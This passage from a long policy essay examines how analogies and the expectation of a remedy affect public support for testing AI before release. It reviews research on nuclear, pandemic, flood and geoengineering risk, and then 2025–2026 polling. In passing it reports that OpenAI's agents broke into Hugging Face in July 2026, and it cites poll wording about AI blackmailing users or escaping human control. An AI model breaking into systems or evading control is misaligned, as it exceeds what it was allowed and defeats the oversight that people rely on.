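Boscarino suggests the explanation is partisan motivated reasoning, in which people give more weight to information that suits their existing views or their party. Republicans already tended to support nuclear power, so they may have heard a reminder of an accident as an attack on their side and defended it. A British study, *Reconciling nuclear risk*, found that after the real accident, supporters of nuclear power similarly kept their view by emphasising the country's need for it.

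A simpler possibility is that Republicans responded to the words "reliable" and "domestic" in an argument for nuclear power, rather than reacting against the comparison. Everyone who heard about an accident also heard that argument, while the group that heard about no accident did not. To separate the two explanations, another group would have to hear the argument without the accident.

The Republican group was also fairly small. If the groups were equal in size, only about 180 Republicans answered without hearing about an accident. Boscarino looked for differences by party, age and distance from a nuclear plant, and checking more subgroups makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. The increase in strong support is too large to dismiss easily for these reasons, but it needs to be replicated.

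Distance from a nuclear plant also seemed to matter. Among people living within 50 miles of one, 28.2 percent of those who heard about an accident wanted the country to use more nuclear power, compared with 34.4 percent of those who did not. Many who heard about an accident seem to have favoured keeping things as they were, an answer chosen by 29.3 percent of them and 17.2 percent of the others. People who lived farther away showed no significant change.

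The experiment is the closest available test of the reactor template, but an analogy could have a stronger or weaker effect on views about AI. Americans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and most had an opinion before they were surveyed. Views on AI are newer and less tied to party, which leaves more room for persuasion. But Chernobyl is a direct example of what can go wrong at a nuclear plant, and people have to accept that AI is similar to nuclear power before they apply that example to AI.

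### Pandora's box and other descriptions of AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment within a nationally representative survey in which some people read about AI as a Pandora's box and others read about it as social progress. The Pandora's box metaphor implies that the harm can't be undone, because in the Greek myth nobody can put back the evils Pandora releases. The group that read about social progress was more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it.

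The result shows that a description can change support for AI policies, but it doesn't show that irreversibility was the reason. One description was favourable and the other was ominous, so they differed in much more than whether people could undo the harm. A better test would compare two equally frightening descriptions, one of a disaster that people eventually repaired and one of a disaster they could not repair. The researchers also showed some participants pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films. The pictures had no effect of their own, but they changed how people responded to the text.

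The FrameWorks Institute has tested more AI metaphors, on a larger scale. Its work on how to talk about AI involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants in the experiments read a short message or none, then answered questions about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm from it. Nearly all of FrameWorks' metaphors are about how AI can reproduce unfairness. One likens AI to an amplifier that turns up existing bias, and another likens it to a rigged game.

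One metaphor that FrameWorks tried in its interviews includes a kind of repair. It compares AI to a high-precision saw that will cut further and further off course if someone sets it up badly, so people must correct it "early and often". The repair here is continual adjustment rather than a single patch or a shutdown. The metaphor could support oversight before release, because someone has to check the saw before it cuts, but it could equally lead people to think they can always fix mistakes later.

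A third project, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), studied which warnings about AI would make people act. In it, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. They found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about existential risk least compelling.

This method ranks messages against each other. It does not show whether any of them increases support for regulation, because the researchers did not compare people who had read a message with people who had read none. The researchers also work for organisations with an interest in influencing the debate. Still, the ranking gives some reason to doubt that talking about the most extreme and permanent outcome motivates people most. Trippenbach and colleagues think people find such threats too remote from their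 own experience. A comparison with a remembered disaster might make them feel less remote.

None of these three projects randomly assigned people to think of an AI failure as a bug, a pandemic or a reactor accident and then measured what they expected to happen next.

### How much one comparison can do

The better-measured experiments suggest that reading one analogy moves opinion by between zero and about 8 percentage points. If 60 percent of people supported a law on AI testing, a comparison with software bugs might reduce that to 55 percent or leave it unchanged. Such an effect could matter in a close vote, but it is much smaller than the gap between parties on many issues. An analogy could also move opinion in the opposite direction from the one intended, as seems to have happened among Republicans in Boscarino's study.

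The part of the effect that passes through beliefs about recovery is probably smaller still. Suppose the bug comparison leads an extra 8 people in every 100 to expect a quick repair, about the same as the increase in expected success in the foreign policy experiments. If a quarter of those 8 then stop supporting the law, support falls by 2 points. To detect a change that small reliably, researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each of two groups. (The next section examines whether expecting a remedy really does reduce support for prevention.)

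An analogy may affect policy support more when it corrects a specific mistake about how a problem works. Boscarino cites an experiment in which Guy and colleagues (2013) compared the build-up of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water filling a bathtub, and more people then supported acting on climate change immediately. The comparison shows that the level keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains away. A similar analogy for AI might explain why a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, instead of only naming a frightening event.

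A template someone has held for years could influence them much more than a sentence in a survey. It may affect which news they notice and which experts they believe. Survey experiments can't measure that influence, because people in the comparison group already have templates of their own. If most participants already think of AI as software, telling half of them that it is like software changes little, even if that belief strongly shapes everyone's views.

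However, long-held comparisons may result from people's opinions rather than shape them. In a survey that Schuman and Corning analysed, 84 percent of Democrats but 41 percent of Republicans chose Vietnam as the analogy for the Iraq War. The comparison may have turned some people against the war, but many Democrats probably found it convincing because they already opposed the war.

Even a real disaster does not always change opinion for long. American support for nuclear power fell right after Three Mile Island but returned to its earlier level within months. The lasting rise in opposition came a few years later. Just after Fukushima, 52 percent of Americans opposed nuclear power, up from 41 percent the year before. But a year after the accident, Gallup found 57 percent in favour, about the same as just before the accident.

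## Whether expecting a cure weakens support for prevention

Someone who trusts engineers to repair a failed AI system may still want it tested before release. Nobody appears to have measured whether that trust reduces support for testing, but researchers have studied similar questions about epidemics, floods and climate change.

Researchers often explain this concern by comparing it to insurance. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, explain that the owner of a building with fire insurance may take fewer precautions because the insurer would bear most of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The equivalent worry in public policy is that people who expect a vaccine, a relief payment or a technical fix will put less effort into prevention. The comparison is loose, since the public has no insurer and would suffer the damage itself if the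 remedy failed. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, suggest that "risk compensation" (taking more risks when one feels better protected) may be a better term.

Cutting back on prevention can be reasonable, because a reliable remedy makes testing less valuable in the cost model described earlier. It is a mistake when people cut back more than the remedy justifies.

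### How a remedy could change people's minds

Suppose people hear that scientists are working on a remedy for some future disaster. The news could affect their support for prevention in at least three ways:

- **Lower perceived threat.** The disaster seems less serious because someone could undo it, so people worry less and see less need to prevent it.
- **Substitution.** People worry as much as before but treat the remedy as a replacement for prevention, especially if it seems cheaper or easier.
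- **Alarm.** People conclude that the problem must be severe if experts are considering such a remedy, or they find the remedy itself frightening. Either reaction gives them a reason to support prevention.

These reactions can cancel out, so the average effect can be zero even when many people change their minds. If the news reassures 5 people in every 100 enough that they stop supporting prevention, and alarms another 5 into supporting it, a survey will show no change in overall support.

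### Vaccine news and social distancing

Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of good news about a cure in *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance*. In a survey experiment in Sweden, they gave some participants information about how safe, effective and available the coming vaccines would be. These participants expected life to return to normal sooner and were less willing to keep their distance from others, follow hygiene advice and stay at home.

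The experiment is valuable because it measured both a belief about recovery and people's willingness to take precautions. It does not prove that the belief affected their willingness, since the vaccine news could have done so in other ways. It also measured willingness by what people said they would do, and some may have behaved differently.

The result is surprising because a coming vaccine is in one respect a reason to be more careful. A person who avoided infection in December might still catch the virus in March if no vaccine were in sight, but if one were a few months away, they might never have to face the virus unprotected. The participants seem to have responded to the approaching end of the pandemic rather than to this reason for holding out a little longer.

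Believing that one is already protected can have a similar effect. *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity* reports experiments on how the idea of immunity from a past infection affected people's plans for the next month. In the second experiment, intended social distancing averaged 3.98 among 480 people in the control group and 3.70 among 403 people in the "Immunity" group. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a survey experiment. Intentions to wear a face covering fell by a similar amount, but intentions to follow hygiene advice did not change.

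The same experiment suggests that the decline is avoidable. The group labelled "Cautious" had a distancing score of 4.01, about the same as the control group, while the group labelled "Incautious" scored 3.61. How someone describes a protection may therefore matter as much as whether they mention it. Unlike actual immunity, news of a future vaccine does not reduce anyone's need to keep their distance.

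### Building behind levees

The worry about false security long predates COVID-19. In the 1940s, the American geographer Gilbert White argued that levees, the banks that hold back rivers, encourage people to settle on flood plains. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe. When an exceptional flood comes over the top, it destroys far more than it would have before the levee was built. Researchers call this the levee effect.

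Suppose a flood plain holds property worth $100 million, and a flood destroys all of it once every ten years on average. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A levee that lets through only one flood every hundred years on average cuts this to $1 million. If people then build until the property is worth $500 million, the expected loss rises to $5 million a year. That is still half the original loss, but each flood that gets through destroys five times as much. The levee would stop reducing the expected loss only if the property grew to ten times its original value.

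Research on the levee effect is based on what people build, which is more convincing evidence than what they say they would do. But cause and effect are harder to separate, because governments tend to put levees where towns are already growing. A levee is also a form of prevention, so the levee effect shows confidence in one protection weakening another, rather than confidence in a cure weakening prevention.

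Expecting government relief may also discourage people from buying flood insurance. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites research showing that only 20 to 27 percent of American households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997, and that government relief often makes up for the lack of insurance. But some uninsured households may not have thought about floods at all, and the figures don't separate them from households that expected the government to help.

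### What voters reward

In their own study, Healy and Malhotra examined whether voters reward a government for what it spends on disasters. They combined records of federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and looked at how the vote for the president's party changed as spending in a county changed. They therefore measured actual votes, but only as county totals.

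Relief spending won votes for the president's party. When it rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that it took roughly $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, won no detectable votes.

Yet preparedness spending prevented much more damage than it cost. A 1 percent increase cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 for every dollar when they included later years and allowed for interest and for flood defences wearing out. This is an average over past projects, and the next project would save somewhat less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.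 Nevertheless, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

When Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, from relief that helps a whole community, such as clearing debris, they found that only the direct payments won votes. Voters may have been rewarding the government for money they received, whatever they thought about prevention. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion many writers draw from these results, that the public wants a cure and has no interest in prevention.

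For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned either approach, 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33 percent brought up relief.

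The same respondents rated imaginary governors who had or had not increased disaster spending. They read that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

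Supporting prevention in a survey commits people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that reached the ballot this way over a similar period. Some of the 11 votes took place soon after a disaster, when supporters had the best chance of winning.

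The most likely explanation for the two studies' different results is that voters want prevention but rarely notice when they get it. Participants were told clearly what the imaginary governors had spent, whereas a real flood-control project gets little attention and a relief payment follows a disaster that everyone has heard about. Gilens and colleagues make this argument but did not test it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment that likewise found the American public to be as interested in preparedness as in relief.

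Neither study varied how much relief people expected. One part of the 2021 survey comes fairly close, because Gilens and colleagues randomly varied the order in which people read arguments for prevention and arguments for relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read the arguments for relief. Reading the arguments for relief therefore weakened support for prevention a little, but support remained high.

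### Carbon removal and reflected sunlight

Climate researchers have run the most direct tests. Prevention here means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and the possible remedies are known as geoengineering. They include removing carbon dioxide from the air and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Many scientists have worried that merely discussing these ideas would give people an excuse to keep polluting.

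A milder version of this worry is that learning about ways to adapt to a warmer climate, such as building sea walls, weakens support for cutting emissions. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no general fall in Americans' stated support for cutting emissions after they read about adaptation.

The evidence on carbon removal is less reassuring. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide. Some of this information indirectly lowered stated support for policies to cut emissions by making climate change seem less threatening.

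An indirect effect does not have to change the total effect. Suppose that reading about carbon removal lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and that each one-point drop in perceived threat lowers support for emission cuts by half a point. The indirect effect is then −0.1. If the same text also gives readers another reason to support cuts, and this raises support by 0.1, average support does not change. The evidence that lower perceived threat reduces support is also correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the information but not the feeling of threat.

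The same four researchers later ran two more experiments. CLOSUP, a University of Michigan research centre, describes the results as mixed in its summary, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo count the work as failing to find moral hazard once the researchers had allowed for the effect of just reminding people about climate change.

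How much the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions seems to depend heavily on how strongly someone promotes it. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that some descriptions of geoengineering lowered Americans' support for cutting emissions, among conservatives and others alike. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) summarise the finding as a decline in support when geoengineering is described as a major solution to climate change. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo read the same experiment as showing a decline under every description, though of varying size.

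### When a remedy raises the alarm

Cherry and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Of those who had first read about solar geoengineering, 68.7 percent supported the tax, compared with 65.5 percent of those who had not.

A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. It became statistically significant, at 3.5 percentage points, only after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers. People gave some of those answers, such as how well they thought the tax would work, after reading the text about geoengineering, which could have influenced them. Adjusting for such answers can bias the comparison, so this is weak evidence that geoengineering raised support, though it is better evidence that support didn't fall by much.

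Other work also supports the alarm mechanism. Cherry and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kahan and colleagues in which the prospect of solar geoengineering made people more concerned about climate change. Merk and Wagner describe a German experiment with about 650 people by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz. Participants who had learned about solar geoengineering spent more of their own money on offsetting carbon emissions, which is stronger evidence than a stated opinion. The researchers suspected that people feared the technology and wanted to make it unnecessary.

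The larger recent experiments mostly find no effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo point out that earlier researchers had often let participants see that the study was about climate change, had not allowed for the effect of merely reminding them of it, or had measured only opinions. They designed their own experiment to avoid all three problems. They hid the climate text among texts on abortion and gene editing, and their 2,284 American participants earned a little money in a quiz that they could give to charity. One group read about solar geoengineering, one about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and one about racism.

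| Outcome | Solar geoengineering | Cutting emissions | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about solar geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in donations or 0.21 points in support for the tax. A smaller decline remains possible, and support for the tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group. The donations were also tiny, at most 30 pence.

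Merk and Wagner used an even larger sample, with about 340,000 observations over three experiments, and measured even smaller actions. They placed Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group and counted how many people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Some advertisements presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy, and others mentioned only clean technology. Balanced messages about geoengineering made little difference. The exceptions involved extreme wording, such as calling geoengineering an excuse invented by oil companies. The experiments measured real actions, but liking a page demands much less of people than accepting a tax.

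These results do not settle what happens when people come to expect a cure. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo told readers about both the possible benefits and the risks of solar geoengineering, and the balanced advertisements in the first of Merk and Wagner's experiments only raised the question of whether it could help. Neither text stated that it would work, so many readers may not have come to expect a cure. In the Swedish vaccine experiment, by contrast, people given the information came to believe that the end of the pandemic was nearer, and they became less careful.

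Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied the quality of the remedy in a social dilemma game, in which everyone gains if the group cuts emissions but each player is tempted to leave the effort to others. The possibility of solar geoengineering generally led players to cut emissions more, but the cuts shrank significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to cut less, while those it could harm cut more to reduce the need for it. A game greatly simplifies politics, but if people outside it are also alarmed by doubtful remedies and reassured by dependable ones, that would explain much of the disagreement between the surveys.

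### What carries over to AI

In most of these studies, the remedy existed or was under development. Drug companies had made vaccines, governments pay relief, and scientists can explain how solar geoengineering would work and what might go wrong. With AI, people often only assume that a remedy exists. Nobody has announced a cure for an AI system that escapes human control, so a person who expects one probably got the idea from something else, such as years of installing software updates.

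An assumed remedy could weaken support for prevention more than a real one. A fair description of solar geoengineering includes its side effects, but someone who only imagines a cure has no side effects or failed trials to consider. If people relax most when a remedy looks effective and certain, someone who assumes engineers could patch any AI model may be more relaxed than someone who has read how difficult this is. This prediction comes from the climate research, and no one has tested it on AI.

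Whether the prospect of a remedy alarms people probably depends on which remedy they have in mind. Software patches are routine, so hearing about one is unlikely to frighten people into supporting stricter laws. Shutting down a region's electricity to stop an AI system seems more like spraying chemicals into the upper atmosphere. News that governments were planning for it might convince people that the danger was serious and raise support for testing. Comparing AI to a software bug could therefore reassure people without causing the alarm that seems to have offset reassurance in some geoengineering studies.

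Preventing AI failures also burdens people less directly. Social distancing disrupted daily life, and the carbon tax in the imaginary referendum had a monthly price. Most voters would give up almost nothing, at least at first, under a law that requires companies to test their models, so they have less reason to persuade themselves that a cure will make the law unnecessary. The companies have a stronger motive to believe this because they would pay for the tests.

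Confidence in a remedy could change people's behaviour even if it did not change their opinions. A hospital that trusts its supplier to roll back a faulty model within a day may connect the model to more of its equipment and keep fewer staff who can work without it. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but together they would make a week-long failure much more harmful, just as building behind a levee makes an exceptional flood more harmful.

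Officials may also overestimate how much the prospect of a cure weakens public support for prevention. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which players in the role of citizens showed no moral hazard, but players in the role of policymakers partly expected them to. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A government could make the same mistake about AI and neglect testing that most people want. It would also have an electoral reason to neglect testing, because payments to the victims of a failure would reach voters directly, while a test that prevents a failure produces no news.

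## What polls show about support for AI oversight before release

Pollsters of many kinds have found that most Americans want safety checks on AI before companies release it. The reasons are harder to establish, because pollsters rarely ask what people expect to happen after a failure. Some of the most relevant polls come from organisations that campaign on AI, so the wording of their questions matters.

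### Reviewing a model first or stepping in afterwards

*AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the poll question that comes closest to a direct choice between prevention and repair. The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents read that some officials fear red tape and slower innovation, while others think advanced AI may need a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market". They then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would "step in mainly after problems occur". Under "safety review", the government would formally review the most advanced models before their wide release. Sixty-eight percent chose safety review, 20 percent chose light-touch oversight and 12 percent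 were unsure.

This is fairly good evidence that voters prefer a government review, but it doesn't show that only 20 percent would rather fix failures afterwards. Both options include some testing before release but differ in who does it. Someone who thinks engineers could repair any failure might still choose the review because they don't trust companies to test their own products.

The institute also asked about oversight in other ways:

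| Proposal | In favour | Against, or for the alternative | Drawback mentioned in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A law requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Required instead of voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
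| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Slower development, too much government influence |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | None |

The 78 percent figure is the least useful for comparing prevention with repair. The "no regulation" option made users solely responsible for illegal activity and imposed no additional rules on the companies that make AI models. A person could reject it just because they wanted companies to pay for the harm they cause, which is a form of repair. The alternative also sounded attractive because it was presented as a way to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

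The AI Policy Institute's report on these results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the questions behind the 78 percent and 65-to-22 results contained no argument against regulation. A chart title in the report also says that each oversight measure tested has the support of at least 65 percent of Republicans. In the toplines, 64 percent of Republicans chose the drug-style review and 62 percent chose required review. These are still clear majorities, so the errors make the results look slightly stronger than they are without changing the overall picture.

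The 86 percent agreed only that there should be an off switch. The question did not mention drawbacks or explain how the switch would work, so some of them might object to a particular switch, such as one that cut off a region's electricity. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and in the published order this one came soon after a statement that there is a "serious risk" of losing control of AI.

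The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The stated margin of error of 4.2 percentage points does not account for how such people may differ from other voters. However, when the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the answers were similar. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, only 50 percent of whom preferred it to voluntary review.

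In October 2025, the American advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults a simpler question: whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76 percent agreed and 12 percent disagreed. In the published order, this question followed one about whether AI could become dangerous, for instance by developing weapons or blackmailing users. "Prove" also sets a very high standard, but most respondents probably meant only that companies should test their products properly.

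### Regulating AI like drugs or like software

In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to developing advanced AI, including regulating it like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine, while a software company usually decides for itself when a program is ready and fixes faults after release.

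Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both the drug model and the software model. Slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, supported by nearly three-quarters. The drug model came second and the software model third, both ahead of an immediate pause until safety is proven, which just under two-thirds supported. Support for each model was therefore between those two figures. Even if only 63 percent supported each, at least 26 percent must have supported both, and the real overlap was probably much larger.

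Technology workers and people who use AI every day ranked the software model first and the drug model second. They may think of AI as one more kind of software. In each group, however, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, so some may have preferred the software model because it sounded less strict. But the respondents who did best on questions about what AI can already do put the drug model first, as did those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert.

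The rankings do not show how large the gaps were, so a first choice may have beaten a third by very little. Some people also supported approaches that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

People can support drug-style review of AI without wanting a drug-style regulator. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Thirty-three percent picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, while 48 percent picked independent experts from outside government and the industry.

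### What "4,000 times" means

Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 percent of 933 Australians in a University of Queensland survey expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation.

The figure seems to be a ratio of deaths per year. Noetel says commercial flights cause about 150 deaths a year and compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At roughly 300 people per aircraft, that would be about 550,000 deaths a year, or nearly 4,000 times as many.

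The figure of 550,000 deaths a year from AI is an expected number, not a count of actual deaths. It is based on forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which Noetel gives as 2 to 12 percent. An expected number of deaths is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For example, a 0.5 percent chance that a disaster kills all 8 billion people within 75 years gives about 530,000 expected deaths a year, even though by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Noetel's larger figure of 30,000 times is based on estimates from AI experts, who expect more danger than the forecasters do.

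The number compares recorded deaths from an established industry with a forecast about future technology. Despite the headline, it does not measure how far Australians misjudge the risk or how safe a particular chatbot is. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) traces the survey results to a technical report from November 2025.

The survey's other answers are a better guide to support for oversight. When forced to choose, 74 percent worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26 percent that it would regulate too much. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In a separate survey in January 2026, Australians favoured both innovation and safety rules, according to *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026), an article for the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation.

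Evidence from other countries is less detailed. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found general support for regulating AI but often only low or middling trust in governments and technology companies to do it well. They also found that people in the United States and Britain were often less optimistic about AI than people in China and India, so Western results may not apply in those two Asian countries.

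### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

American universities and news organisations, which have less at stake in these debates than campaign groups, have also found majorities for regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of 1,397 adults surveyed in late March said the government was not doing enough, up from 69 percent in April 2025.

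These polls found substantial support for regulation in the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident was probably not the main reason people wanted it.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share answering "too little" had risen to 68 percent when people were surveyed again between June 16 and July 19. The increase was not statistically significant. This survey, too, essentially measured opinion before the incident, because it ended two days before the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

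In another large survey, researchers led by Rutgers University questioned 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, a period that began before the news and ended after it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. These totals cannot show whether anyone changed their mind when the news came out.

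Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from September 24 to 27, in which 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. This figure is higher than the 74 percent in March, but the difference doesn't show that support rose, because the two polls asked different questions. A person can think the government already does enough and still support independent standards.

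Only a few questions had the same wording before and after the break-in:

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
| AI should be one of the government's top five priorities (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October 2026 |

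Support for more regulation rose by 6 points in ten months. Before the break-in, Quinnipiac recorded a rise of 5 points in eleven months on a similar question. The two rates are close, so there is no clear sign that the break-in made support grow faster.

The importance people gave to AI changed much more, and most of the recorded increase came after July. This timing does not isolate the effect of the break-in, because other events could also have made AI seem more important. By September, some AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and midterm candidates were arguing about data centres. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) also describes a set of voluntary safety measures that President Trump agreed with the industry around the time people were answering these polls.

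In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

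None of these pollsters asked whether OpenAI and Hugging Face had recovered well. People could have told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent standards whether they had concluded from the incident that companies can clean up after an AI failure or that companies cannot control their own systems.

### How firm the agreement is

Many people want the government to check AI models before release, which is puzzling if many also expect engineers to repair AI failures. Perhaps they support checks because the idea sounds sensible, without having thought much about it.

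Some polls suggest that voters give AI low priority, even when they think it is dangerous. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that almost everyone who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. That poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so its sponsor had no obvious interest in making AI look unimportant. In October, Navigator Research found that three times as many people chose inflation as a top-five priority as chose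 AI.

Many people also know little about the technology. When the Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48 percent, no better than guessing would give on true-or-false questions. Daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

But people can have a firm opinion on an issue they give low priority. Most people probably want the government to inspect restaurant kitchens, though hardly anyone chooses a president on that basis. Low priority helps explain why politicians can ignore the majority who support AI testing, but not why most people support it.

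Opinions that people make up on the spot should also change a lot when pollsters ask again. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both of their 2026 surveys. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's future effect on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI, where 1 would mean a perfect match in how people ranked relative to each other. People's general outlook on AI was therefore about as stable as their reports of using it. The researchers did not publish this correlation for the regulation question, though the overall result for that question barely changed.

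Pollsters can make a temporary ban on more powerful AI look popular or unpopular by changing the alternative. In AI Policy Institute polling, 63 percent chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. These answers aren't necessarily evidence of unstable opinions, since both make sense if most people like standards best, a ban second and no regulation least.

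The answer options can also change how negative people seem about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about AI's overall effect and let people answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good. Fifty-two percent chose that answer, and 39 percent said AI does more harm than good. Questions about oversight vary in the same way, but a majority has supported it whether pollsters called it testing, review, standards or strict regulation. People agreeing without much thought could explain some of the difference between 59 and 86 percent, but probably not most of the support.

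### Whether the checks seem free

Voters might also support testing because it appears to have no drawbacks. This explanation fits the questions that mention none, including the one on mandatory standards that drew 78 percent support.

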